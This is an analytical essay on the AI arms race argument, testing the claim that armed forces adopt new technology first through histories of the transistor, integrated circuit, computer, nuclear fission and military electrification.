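# The AI arms race argument, and whether new technology reaches the military first

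## What is claimed, and what “first” and “arms race” mean

The AI arms race argument is a line of reasoning about competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that rival states, above all the United States and China, are racing for AI, that the leader will dominate, and that slowing down therefore means losing. Analysts have written of such a race since the mid-2010s. The argument often rests on a belief about history, that armed forces get new technology before anyone else does. It often comes with a warning too, that countries in a hurry will put dangerous systems to work. Put together, the reasoning has three steps:

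1. Armed forces reliably put new science and technology to use before civilians do. This is the military-first claim.
2. AI is therefore the object of an arms race between states.
3. Competition in that race pushes unsafe systems into use.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. An army can be the earliest user of a new radio without any rival hurrying to match it. States can race with technology that civilians had long before them. Britain and Germany competed in steam-driven battleships before 1914, and steam engines had pumped water out of mines since the early eighteenth century. Companies can rush unsafe products to market with no army involved. Engineers can also add safeguards in the middle of an arms race. In the 1950s, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up nuclear weapons against each other, Bell Telephone Laboratories designed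 a redundant transistor circuit for the Nike Hercules missile, so that the failure of one component could not explode the warhead near the launching crew. *The Transistor* (1958), in the laboratory's own magazine, Bell Laboratories Record, describes the circuit. This one case shows that an arms race doesn't always make engineers careless, but it proves little about arms races in general.

A reader could also accept all three steps but reject the conclusion that slowing down means losing. That conclusion also depends on the premise that a lead in AI is large and lasting enough to outweigh the downsides of pursuing it.

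### Four meanings of “first”

People who disagree about whether armed forces had a technology first are often dating different events. The word has at least four meanings:

- **First to pay for research:** whose money supported the work that led to the technology.
- **First to invent:** who made the first version that worked.
- **First operational use:** the first time the technology does a real job for its user, as opposed to a demonstration or trial.
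- **First widespread adoption:** who first reached routine use across most of the organisations that could benefit.

The claim that new technology reaches the military first is about use, so first operational use is the fair test of it. Its defenders can easily end up citing research budgets instead, which show only who paid for the research. The conclusions people draw from the claim tend to depend on widespread adoption, since a single early device adds little to a country's strength.

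### The transistor

Whether the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube, reached the military first depends on almost every choice of what "first" means. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, the American telephone company, and its director wanted a substitute for the huge numbers of repeaters and relays that long-distance calls would otherwise require. The Defense Department did not directly fund the laboratory's transistor work, according to Mowery (2011) in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*. History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor* credits the military with driving and funding the search for an alternative to the tube, which describes the wartime work on materials better than the Bell project. The first transistor used a kind of germanium that a Purdue University group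 had developed for the wartime radar programme. The US Army Signal Corps kept funding Purdue's research after 1945, so the armed forces would have paid for the transistor if Purdue had finished first.

Riordan and Hoddeson (1997), in *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*, use the inventors' notebooks to date the first working transistor to 16 December 1947 and its demonstration to Bell executives to a week later. According to IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, Bell began looking for a solid-state amplifier in 1936, moved the staff to other projects from 1939 and resumed only in 1945. The magazine concludes that the war delayed the invention and that military spending sped up its adoption. Officers saw the device on 22 June 1948 and decided not to classify it. Classification could have kept it out of civilian hands for years.

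First operational use is much harder to settle. There are two civilian candidates. The first is AT&T's direct dialling, which Riordan and Hoddeson say used transistors "as early as 1952". However, the June 1958 Bell Laboratories Record dates the introduction of the main machine of this kind, a card reader that chose routes for long-distance calls, to only five years earlier. The second is the Sonotone 1010, a hearing aid that Hearing Aid Museum's *Sonotone 1010 Hybrid Hearing Aid* dates to 29 December 1952. Computer History Museum's *1952* notes that it cost $229.50 and contained two vacuum tubes and one transistor.

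By then the armed forces were already buying transistors heavily. Manufacturers had made about 90,000 of the original type by 1952 and sold them mainly to the military, according to History of Computer Communications. Time's *Transistorized Aid*, which reported the hearing aid's launch, said the public had waited partly because the military wanted so many. But these purchases don't show when the military first put transistors to use. Bell's military work began around 1951 with feasibility studies and exploratory models. The laboratory's account gives no date for the first military equipment to enter production with large numbers of transistors, a pair of sets for sending radar data over telephone lines, and it adds that security rules kept many applications out of print. Equipment could also take a long time to enter use after delivery. The Air Force's transistorised guidance computer for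 the Atlas missile arrived in April 1955 and became operational only in September 1957. Civilians were first by a small margin on the published record, but a secret military use in 1951 or 1952 would reverse the order.

Transistors were first widely adopted in a civilian product, the hearing aid. By 1954, 97 percent of hearing aids used only transistors. Military equipment had to work in jungles and in the arctic, and early germanium transistors performed badly when the temperature changed. By 1958 Bell expected almost every new military system to use transistors extensively, but many systems in the field still ran on tubes. Between 1955 and 1960 the federal government took between 36 and 48 percent of American semiconductor shipments by value, and a higher share of transistors alone.

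The order changed again with the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Texas Instruments developed it largely with its own money. According to Mowery's figures, the government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962, 55 percent in 1965 and 10 percent in 1978. By the 1970s, chips built to military specifications often performed worse than commercial ones. The technology therefore looks military first in 1962, but by 1978 the armed forces look like a small customer with older parts. The economist Vernon Ruttan studied a separate question, whether such a technology would have arrived without military money.

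Invention and adoption can be even more separate. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and the government kept it secret until 1997. Three American researchers independently invented it for civilian use in 1976. IEEE-USA InSight credits the civilian version with making internet commerce possible.

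### General-purpose technologies

Some technologies have so many uses that no single “first” describes them. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies “Engines of Growth?”*, gave the criteria that later writers have mostly followed:

- **Pervasiveness:** many other sectors use the technology as an input.
- **Improvement:** it has an inherent potential to keep getting better.
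- **Complementary innovation:** progress in it makes research and development in the sectors that use it more productive.

Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. People often put AI in the same class.

The last criterion also implies that much of the benefit arrives only after the user has redesigned other things. When Bell's engineers looked at replacing tubes with transistors in the existing equipment that carried several calls on one line, they found it would save little, because years of effort had already made that equipment cheap. So they turned to a different method, sending speech as coded pulses, and built a system that carried 24 conversations on two pairs of wires, twelve times as many as before. Bell, which had invented the transistor, was still testing that system in 1958. Being first to use a general-purpose technology therefore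 doesn't guarantee an early benefit, and the date of first operational use of such a technology is a poor guide to who ends up stronger.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

In the study of international relations, an arms race is a situation in which rival states build up weapons or armed forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. Both conditions are necessary, so a state that arms quickly because its generals have influence at home is not in an arms race, and neither are two old enemies who replace their tanks at the normal rate. Companies competing for customers are not in an arms race either, unless states are using the products to build military strength against one another.

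The usual example is the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany began building a battle fleet in 1898. Britain, an island that depended on imported food and on having the strongest navy, built more ships in response. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete, including Britain's own large stock. Both countries then spent heavily to compete in building ships of the new type.

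Part of the explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond. This happens because the same weapons can often be used for defence or attack, and no government can be certain what another intends. A British minister could see a new battleship as protection for the food supply while his German counterpart saw it as a threat to German trade, and both could be right. Each response alarms the other side again, so two governments that want only to be left alone can spend a great deal and end up no safer.

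Some arms races happen instead because one state wants to overturn the existing order. Slowing down may calm a build-up driven by the security dilemma, if the other side can observe the restraint, but it gives an expansionist state an opening. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many past arms races left states worse off, with wasted money, soured relations and a higher risk of war. But he allows that racing can make sense even for a state that seeks only security, for instance when attack is easier than defence, or when new technology wipes out an existing lead, as the *Dreadnought* did to Britain's. So establishing that something is an arms race does not settle whether a country should take part.

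The word “race” also implies a finish line, but the naval race had none, since no particular ship would have ended it. Some accounts date its end to 1912 and others to the outbreak of war in 1914. After the First World War, the victors began another naval build-up, which they halted for a time by treaty.

The invention of the transistor, by contrast, was a race that one group could win. In June 1948 William Shockley of Bell Labs anxiously asked an Army scientist whether the Purdue group had found the same effect. The scientist replied, in an answer Mowery quotes, that they had not but were probably only six months away. That lead decided who got the patent and the Nobel Prize. An open-ended competition to make and sell transistors followed, and Texas Instruments, not AT&T, produced the first commercially successful one in 1954.

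For AI the difference is large. Some people expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will give its first owner permanent power over everyone else. On that view there is a finish line, and whoever is a month late could lose everything. If AI instead improves and spreads as electronics did, a month's delay would set a country back by something closer to a month's worth of advantage, and it could often catch up.

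### What evidence would count

Famous examples cannot establish the military-first claim, because anyone can choose ones that suit their view, such as radar or the hearing aid. A fair test needs a list of important technologies chosen without regard to the answer, and the same meaning of “first” for every entry. The claim is that the pattern is reliable, so a clear majority of military first uses would support it and frequent civilian firsts would count against it. Secrecy may hide some military uses. IEEE-USA InSight points out that innovations that war prevented are missing from the record, a bias that no list can correct. AI's history needs a separate check, because AI could be an exception to the general pattern, whatever that is.

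A claim that states are racing requires evidence that their military programmes are growing unusually fast and that officials made decisions because of what a rival was doing. Steady growth, or growth explained by private profit, would count against the claim. Speeches about a race are weak evidence, since the speakers often want funding. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and this belief drove spending. A claim that China is racing therefore needs evidence about China, not only about what US officials fear.

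The claim about safety is that racing reduces precaution, meaning the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer before using it. An accident during a race does not show that the race caused it, because developers without rivals can also be careless. Better evidence would be a developer that shortened its tests or released a system earlier when a competitor drew close, with internal documents showing that this was the reason. Precaution that held steady or increased as competition grew would count against the claim. The evidence is harder to interpret for loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions harm them, because a developer could skimp on precaution for years before anything visibly went wrong.

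## How military money brings a technology forward

The best argument for the military-first claim is economic. A new technology usually starts out expensive, unreliable and worse at most jobs than what it might replace, so hardly anyone wants to buy it. Armed forces often do, because small improvements can be valuable to them, such as a slight weight reduction that gives a missile a longer range, and because they don't go bankrupt if they overpay. If most technologies begin this way, armed forces should usually get them first.

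### The early buyer

Military money first pays for research that has no foreseeable customers. Between 1950 and 1953 the US Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which tried to shrink electronic circuits and automate their assembly. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that the Army Signal Corps later spent $26 million on a different approach. A company would struggle to justify such spending, since the payoff may be twenty years away and much of it may go to other firms.

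The armed forces buy early units at prices that civilians refuse. In the middle and late 1950s they paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did, partly because they wanted different devices. In 1954 a silicon transistor cost $23.95 and a germanium one $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. But silicon worked across a wider range of temperatures, which the armed forces needed.

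Militaries also put up with faults that would drive civilian buyers away, if the technology performs well enough. Early military jets burned too much fuel and often needed new engines. Air forces flew them anyway because they were fast, while airlines waited more than a decade for jets they could afford to run. This tolerance has limits. A 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily, and such unreliability was a reason to pay for something new.

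Large orders then give manufacturers practice. Mowery reports that early semiconductor makers cut their production costs by 20 to 30 percent each time their cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in output, or about ten doublings, reduces costs to between 3 and 11 percent of their original level. The armed forces also paid in instalments before delivery, so that small firms didn't run out of cash, and often insisted that a second company be able to make the same part, which spread know-how through the industry.

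Eventually the price falls far enough for civilian buyers to enter the market. There are many more of them, so the military share shrinks even if the armed forces keep buying more.

The prospect of a large military order can bring a technology forward even if the armed forces neither invent it nor pay for its invention. Mowery compares this prospect to a prize. Texas Instruments spent its own money on the integrated circuit because it expected the military to buy it.

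### Ruttan's six industries

Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, made the fullest case that this process shaped the modern economy. He had already written a textbook on technology and growth that paid little attention to the military, and he took up the subject "with considerable reluctance". He set out the argument in Ruttan (2005), in *Military Procurement and Technology Development*, and again in a book and a lecture that share a title, Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*

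He wrote a short history of each industry from published accounts, then judged how it would have developed without military research and purchases. The lecture covers aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. He concluded that commercial development would have been "substantially delayed" in every case, and he gave more weight to purchases than to research because purchases drove costs down.

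Boeing's engineers wanted to build a jet airliner in the late 1940s but doubted that early sales would cover the cost of developing it. An Air Force order for a jet tanker solved the problem. The rockets that put communications and weather satellites into orbit existed because the armed forces and NASA had already spent enormous sums. The Defense Department paid for the computer network that became the internet, and Ruttan thought no other organisation was ready to do so on that scale. He cited two historians who estimated that military support brought computers forward by ten years or more, and he argued that nuclear power would not have been developed at all without such support.

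However, Ruttan doubted that defence procurement would play this role again. Defence purchases had fallen to less than half of their 1985 peak. The Pentagon had stopped trying to keep several contractors in competition, and the number with sales above $1 billion dropped from fifteen to four between 1993 and 1996. Planners had also turned to short-term tactical needs after the Cold War, which gave them less reason to fund research that might take decades. In the abstract of his book, Ruttan makes an exception for a major war.

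He didn't expect private companies to fill the gap either, since few can wait twenty years for a return. He forecast incremental change and slower growth over the next half century, but acknowledged that such forecasts are unreliable. In the mid-1970s, he wrote, he would have seen little commercial promise in the AI research the Pentagon had funded since the early 1960s.

### The integrated circuit

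The integrated circuit, or chip, fits the early-buyer account better than almost any other technology. The American armed forces wanted smaller electronics in the 1950s, and each service funded its own programme to develop them, but none of these programmes produced the chip. Jack Kilby built the first working one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor designed a version that factories could mass-produce.

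These early chips were slow, replaced only a handful of parts each, and sold for many times the price of those parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. But they were small and used little power. In 1961 Texas Instruments built the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 chips did the work of 8,500 separate components.

*Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) lists what the first serious customers paid for chips. The Navy bought 64 of Kilby's circuits at $1,000 each to test them for the Polaris missile, but they had to be assembled by hand and arrived in 1962, too late to use. That year the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was designing the guidance computer for NASA's Apollo moon programme, bought 100 Fairchild chips at $43.50 each and received them within days. The first series of Apollo computers then used nearly 200,000 chips at $20 to $30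 each, and the second series, which flew on every crewed mission, used 800,000. The drop from $1,000 to $43.50 came mostly from replacing hand assembly with a better design, while the later drop came more from volume. Fairchild couldn't keep up with the Apollo orders, which took 60 percent of American chip production in 1963, so it tried a new way of growing silicon layers that raised the share of usable chips more than 25 times.

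The Air Force's Minuteman II nuclear missile was the other big customer, and by 1965 it had overtaken Apollo. Its guidance contractor bought $16 million worth of chips that year, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). Slomovic reprints the sales figures for the whole American industry, from which the purchases of other buyers follow by subtraction:

| Year | Federal government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
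|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates, and Mowery's share for 1965 is lower, at 55 percent. Even so, government purchases rose every year while the government's share fell, because civilian buyers arrived so quickly. The first computer on sale with integrated circuits, the SDS 92, shipped in 1964. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, had considered integrated circuits for its System/360 computers but rejected them, and didn't ship a computer that used them until 1969.

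But some federal demand for chips was civilian. NASA is a civilian agency, and its Apollo computer was the largest user of chips until Minuteman overtook it. The first chips in orbit flew in 1963 on a NASA scientific satellite that measured conditions between the planets. This is the earliest operational use on the published record, ahead of any missile. The United States did go to the moon to beat the Soviet Union, so a defender of the military-first claim could count Apollo as military. But if every project with a Cold War motive counts, the claim becomes much easier to satisfy and much less informative about armed forces.

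### The electronic computer

Computers are a stronger case, because armed forces paid for the early machines and used them first. In early 1944, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began using Colossus, a special-purpose electronic machine for attacking German teleprinter ciphers, and they had ten of them by the end of the war. The first general-purpose electronic computer was ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army at a cost of nearly half a million dollars. The Army wanted it to calculate artillery tables, but the war ended before it was ready, and its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb.

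Civilian computers followed about seven years after Colossus and five after ENIAC. ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, founded a company in 1946, and the US Census Bureau received their first UNIVAC in 1951. Later customers paid more than $1 million for one. In November 1951 J. Lyons and Company, a British chain of tea shops, began using its own computer, LEO, to calculate the value of its bakeries' output.

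Ruttan bases his claim about delay mostly on what happened next. Neither Remington Rand, which bought Eckert and Mauchly's company, nor other makers of office equipment showed much enthusiasm for selling computers to businesses. According to Ruttan, the Korean War brought IBM into the field. IBM called its first machine of this kind the Defense Calculator, then renamed it the 701. The first one to leave the company went to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in March 1953. IBM later built 54 computers for SAGE, the Air Force's system for tracking enemy bombers, and learned how to make transistorised computers in the process.

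In *Review article*, a hostile assessment of Ruttan's book, Brauer (2007) objects that computing was on its way regardless. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States and Konrad Zuse in Germany all had working machines in 1941, and in Brauer's view the war merely supplied a rich sponsor at the right moment. Neither 1941 machine went into regular service, so the codebreakers were still the first to put a computer to operational use. But the two machines weaken the claim that civilians would have needed another ten years. LEO weakens it too, because Lyons, a catering company, built it without a military order. However, LEO copied a Cambridge University computer whose design came from the ENIAC team's plans for a successor, so Lyons was also drawing on work that the US Army had paid for.

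Colossus contributed very little to civilian computing because Britain broke up most of the machines and kept the project secret until the 1970s. Military use of a technology can therefore come years before civilian use without making civilian use happen any sooner.

### Nuclear fission

Of the three technologies, fission is the clearest case of one that reached the military first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists at a civilian institute in Berlin, discovered in 1938 that they could split uranium atoms. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, after the US Army had taken charge of building a bomb. The project cost about $2 billion. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August.

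The first civilian use came only a year later, when the government's reactor at Oak Ridge began supplying radioactive isotopes to hospitals and laboratories. Nuclear electricity first reached a grid in June 1954, from a small Soviet reactor at Obninsk. Britain's Calder Hall followed in 1956, and its reactors also made plutonium for bombs. The first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began operating in December 1957. It used a water-cooled design because the Navy had chosen one for its submarines in 1950.

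Ruttan said nuclear power "would not have been developed at all" without the military. He quoted Chauncey Starr, an industry veteran, who guessed that in a peaceful world scientists would have treated fission as an academic curiosity and built small reactors to make isotopes. This is plausible, since enriching uranium required huge plants that no electricity company would have paid for. Brauer disputes Ruttan's claim and points out that nuclear plants supplied only 20 percent of American electricity in 2004, which makes nuclear power an odd choice for a study of general-purpose technologies.

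Fission doesn't support the last part of the early-buyer account, in which costs fall until civilians want to buy. Electricity from Shippingport cost several times as much as electricity from coal. Power companies still ordered many reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, assuming that a reactor was "just another way to boil water". But inflation-adjusted construction costs quadrupled in little more than a decade, and no American company ordered a new plant from 1979 through the end of the century. Ruttan himself cites research arguing that the industry settled on the submarine design before anyone had properly tested the alternatives. If so, the Navy brought nuclear power forward but also left civilians with a reactor that may not have been the best one for them.

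### What the cases leave out

The early-buyer account explains how a technology gets cheaper, but Ruttan's finding that it would have arrived later without military orders doesn't settle who used it first. Military orders could have brought the commercial computer forward by ten years even if a bank had used a computer before any army did. Showing that Ruttan exaggerated the delay wouldn't refute the military-first claim either. Brauer rejects most of Ruttan's argument about semiconductors, yet describes the military as "the most important early adopter", which is close to what the claim requires.

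Early buyers outside the military can also bring a technology forward if they care a great deal about performance and not much about price. NASA was one such buyer, and so were the people who bought the first transistor hearing aids. Higgs, in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, another review of Ruttan's book, calls the military side "almost incidental". He thinks the important factor was government money, which the US government happened to spend most freely on defence.

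Higgs also thinks that Ruttan chose his industries because he already knew the government had been important in them, which is a serious problem for using the book as evidence of a general pattern. Brauer lists technologies that Ruttan could have studied instead, including container shipping, pharmaceuticals and the electron microscope, all of which had civilian origins and later served the armed forces. Ruttan himself discusses one counterexample, biotechnology, which he expected to be among the most important technologies of this century. For its first three decades, its funding came almost entirely from foundations and civilian agencies. When American and Soviet defence agencies became interested in biological weapons, they had to get the expertise from university and health laboratories.

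Some of Ruttan's details are wrong too. He put the defence share of semiconductor sales in 1960 at almost 80 percent, but the Commerce Department figures that Slomovic reprints give 48 percent for the entire federal government. He also wrote that IBM's System/360 used integrated circuits, but IBM had decided against them. Both mistakes make the military's influence look larger or faster than it was. Neither refutes his general argument, since 48 percent is a very large share for one customer.

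### An unusual half-century

Most of Ruttan's evidence comes from the United States between about 1940 and 1990, when defence paid for a very large share of research. In 1960 the country accounted for 69 percent of the world's spending on research and development, and its defence research alone made up 36 percent of the world total, according to *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a report on what global research trends mean for the Defense Department. Defence therefore paid for about half of all American research. With that much military funding, many new technologies were bound to reach the military early.

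That share has since fallen from 36 percent to about 3 percent. The United States spent 0.285 percent of its national income on defence research in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and Other OECD Countries' Government Expenditures on Defense R&D*. American spending on research of every kind was about 2.8 percent of national income, so defence paid for roughly a tenth of it. The country did a little over a quarter of the world's research by then, and a tenth of that is about 3 percent of the world total. This is a rough estimate, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that the share fell steeply.

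According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States relied on civilian industry to underwrite its weapons development through the Second World War. The country had neglected military research between the wars, and it caught up in radar largely because American companies already had much of the necessary knowledge.

In the chip industry, the military tried to act as the early buyer after its share of the market had become much smaller. The government's share of semiconductor sales fell from 48 percent in 1960 to 6 percent in 1973. Chipmakers lost interest in military work, which brought small orders and demanding specifications, and military chips fell behind commercial ones. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for its own use. Its cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Slomovic judged that the first phase met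 its technical goals. But in 1988 only one system, a version of the F-111 aircraft, was getting the new chips, partly because the managers of weapons programmes didn't want to risk an untried technology. Intel refused to take part and was about to release a commercial chip with more than a million transistors.

The early-buyer process can still work where armed forces are almost the only customer, as they are for stealth aircraft. For a technology with a large civilian market, the developer may not want military money. In 2013 Schaft, a small Japanese company, came first in a robotics contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. Google, which had just bought Schaft, soon withdrew it from further work for the Defense Department.

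## Why armed forces are slow with general-purpose technologies

Google could take Schaft out of military work because it didn't need the Pentagon's money. Companies with large civilian markets also employ most of the engineers, so armed forces that want a civilian technology have to compete for the people who understand it. This matters most for general-purpose technologies, because most of their uses are civilian. An army can get its first few computers early by placing a big order, but using them routinely throughout the force takes thousands of trained people and years of reorganisation, which are much harder to buy.

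Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, set out a theory of this delay in *Engines of power* (2023). They argue that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but late, and partly by raising industrial output. The theory is about widespread adoption, so it could be right even if armed forces were always the first to try a new device.

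### Breadth, output and delay

Ding and Dafoe took their theory from economics. Economists study how an invention spreads from industry to industry and raises productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Ding and Dafoe treat the branches of an armed force as industries and replace productivity with military effectiveness, meaning how well a force converts its resources into fighting power.

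The first feature of a general-purpose technology is its wide range of uses. A computer's ability to process data helps an army aim weapons, manage supplies and break codes, and its military value is the sum of these uses. Nuclear fission had far fewer military uses, though the main one was very destructive. Ruttan counted aircraft among the general-purpose technologies, but Ding and Dafoe exclude them because an aircraft engine has too few uses. A wide range of uses also makes a technology's effects hard to foresee, because many of them depend on other inventions that nobody has made yet.

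A general-purpose technology also strengthens an army that doesn't use it, because factories that do can produce more weapons. Ding and Dafoe cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively, apart from any advantage of size. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, Europe's share of world manufacturing rose during the industrial revolution from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Industry can't explain all of that expansion, since Europeans had conquered much of the Americas long before 1790.

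Armies, like factories, are slow to benefit from a general-purpose technology because they must first change their equipment, organization and skills. An old factory ran all its machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced only the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools, a new factory layout and workers who understood electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919, but their full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s.

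Armed forces have to make similar changes with less access to skilled people. The civilian economy has more uses for the technology, so it attracts most of the investment and talent, and civilian firms set the technical standards. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the forces that benefit most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. A rich country with a weak electrical industry would therefore be slow to electrify its army.

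### Electricity

Electricity is the main case. The dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, dates from 1866. The transformer, which changes the voltage so that current can travel long distances cheaply, followed in 1886. These two inventions and later generators made electric power available for almost any purpose.

People at the time expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought an electrical weapon would be powerful enough to bring peace to the world. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that electric currents would make guns obsolete by 1950. Experts also misjudged the less glamorous uses. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer with more than 130 inventions, had urged the Navy for years to train more electricians, yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the preprint of *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe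 (2021) trace the idea of electrical rays into the 1930s, when the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about a rumoured German death ray. He thought it unlikely and preferred to work on radio detection, which became radar.

In practice, armed forces used electricity mostly for lighting, power and communications. French troops used searchlights to find the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870–71, and by 1898 all the forts in New York harbour had dynamos to power searchlights. The Royal Navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s. HMS *Dreadnought* and its successors depended on electrical rangefinders and communications to aim their heavy guns together at long range. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines at sea. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, a German offer of alliance to Mexico that helped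 bring the United States into the war.

Few of these uses spread quickly. *Engines of power* gives dates for four of them, from which the intervals follow:

| Military use | First introduced | Widespread adoption | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of naval guns (Britain) | early 1870s | 1914, in half the battle fleet | about 40 years |
| Radio on warships (Britain) | 1900 | 1914 | 14 years |
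| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938, in Germany | about 20 years |
| Electrically powered machine guns (US Army) | 1950s | 1960s | about 10 years |

Some delays had little to do with the technology. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let someone on land give orders to captains who had made their own decisions at sea. Low pay was also a problem. Shortly before the First World War, a sergeant who worked as an electrician in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Even leading armed forces relied on volunteers from industry to run their electrical equipment during that war.

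The US Army also had to give up its own technical standard. Until 1898 it preferred direct current for all its electrical projects, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate systems for coastal forts became expensive, so the Army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

The use of electricity on British warships grew for decades. In the 1880s a first-class ship carried three dynamos of about 16 kilowatts each. After the Second World War, single generators of 1,000 kilowatts came into use, and by 1960 electrical installations made up 30 percent of a British warship's cost. Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, about 75 years after the dynamo.

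That figure makes armed forces look slower than they were, because it includes years when the devices they would later adopt had not yet been invented. Radar counts as a delayed use of electricity because Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888 that radio waves reflect off objects, but nobody had a working radar in 1890. The date for naval guns has a similar flaw. By 1914 half the British fleet had director firing, in which one trigger fired all the guns together, a much more advanced system than the Navy had installed in the 1870s. Ding and Dafoe also pair electric firing with a motor invented in 1886, more than ten years after the Navy had started using electric firing.

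The evidence on industrial output is weaker still. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe's preprint credits cheap electricity with such surges, but this comparison sets a stock of aircraft against a yearly rate of production, and Britain had also started spending enormous sums on aircraft. Economists disagree about the peacetime benefit too. One analysis of manufacturing in five countries cast doubt on whether electrification raised productivity at all, though later research based on patents found that it did. Electric factories surely helped the United States build more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, but these figures can't show how much they helped.

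### Britain and Russia

Early use and official support did not put Russia among the leaders in the military use of electricity by 1914. Russia was the first country to practise electronic warfare, jamming the radio transmissions of Japanese battleships in 1904 during the Russo-Japanese War. It had also adopted electric mines early. They damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from the Russian mine school. The Russian military also sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic electrical firms.

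In August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, in East Prussia, and captured about 100,000 men. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. The Russians lacked the skills to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. A history of military communications that Ding and Dafoe cite blames the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication". Britain, by contrast, had an effective wireless network and recruited some of its best electrical engineers for signals intelligence.

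Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to civilian industry. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off these imports, Russian firms could not make the parts. The mine specialists were excellent, but Russia had few other groups like them, and an army needs more than one small group of experts to run its telephones, radios and searchlights.

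Another possible explanation is that Russia's armed forces were bad at adopting any complicated technology, because Russia was poorer than Britain and had a less developed economy. Ding and Dafoe use the submarine to test this.

### The submarine as a comparison

Submarines changed naval warfare and reached the world's navies at about the same time as radio. But they had few uses besides attacking ships, and almost none in civilian life, so they were not a general-purpose technology. If general poverty or military conservatism had slowed Russia's adoption of radio, Russia should have fallen behind in submarines too, whereas it could have kept up in submarines if the obstacle was a weak electrical industry.

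Russia did fairly well with submarines. It had 18 before the First World War, and the best classes were as good as their foreign counterparts. In 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the first submarine built to lay mines. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight there in 1916–17. In the Black Sea, Russian submarines sank or captured 25 ships. Russia's civilian shipbuilding was weak, but a submarine force needed only a few specialists, whom the navy could train.

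The comparison makes it less likely that Russia failed at electrification simply because it was backward, but it doesn't establish that civilian industry was the cause. The most vivid evidence of electrical failure comes from the army, while the submarines belonged to the navy, and the two services may have differed in money, education or leadership. The Russian navy did have electrical problems, including its dependence on German radio equipment during the war with Japan. But submarines also ran on electric motors and batteries, and Russia depended on Germany for parts of their propulsion, so the two technologies are not as separate as the test requires.

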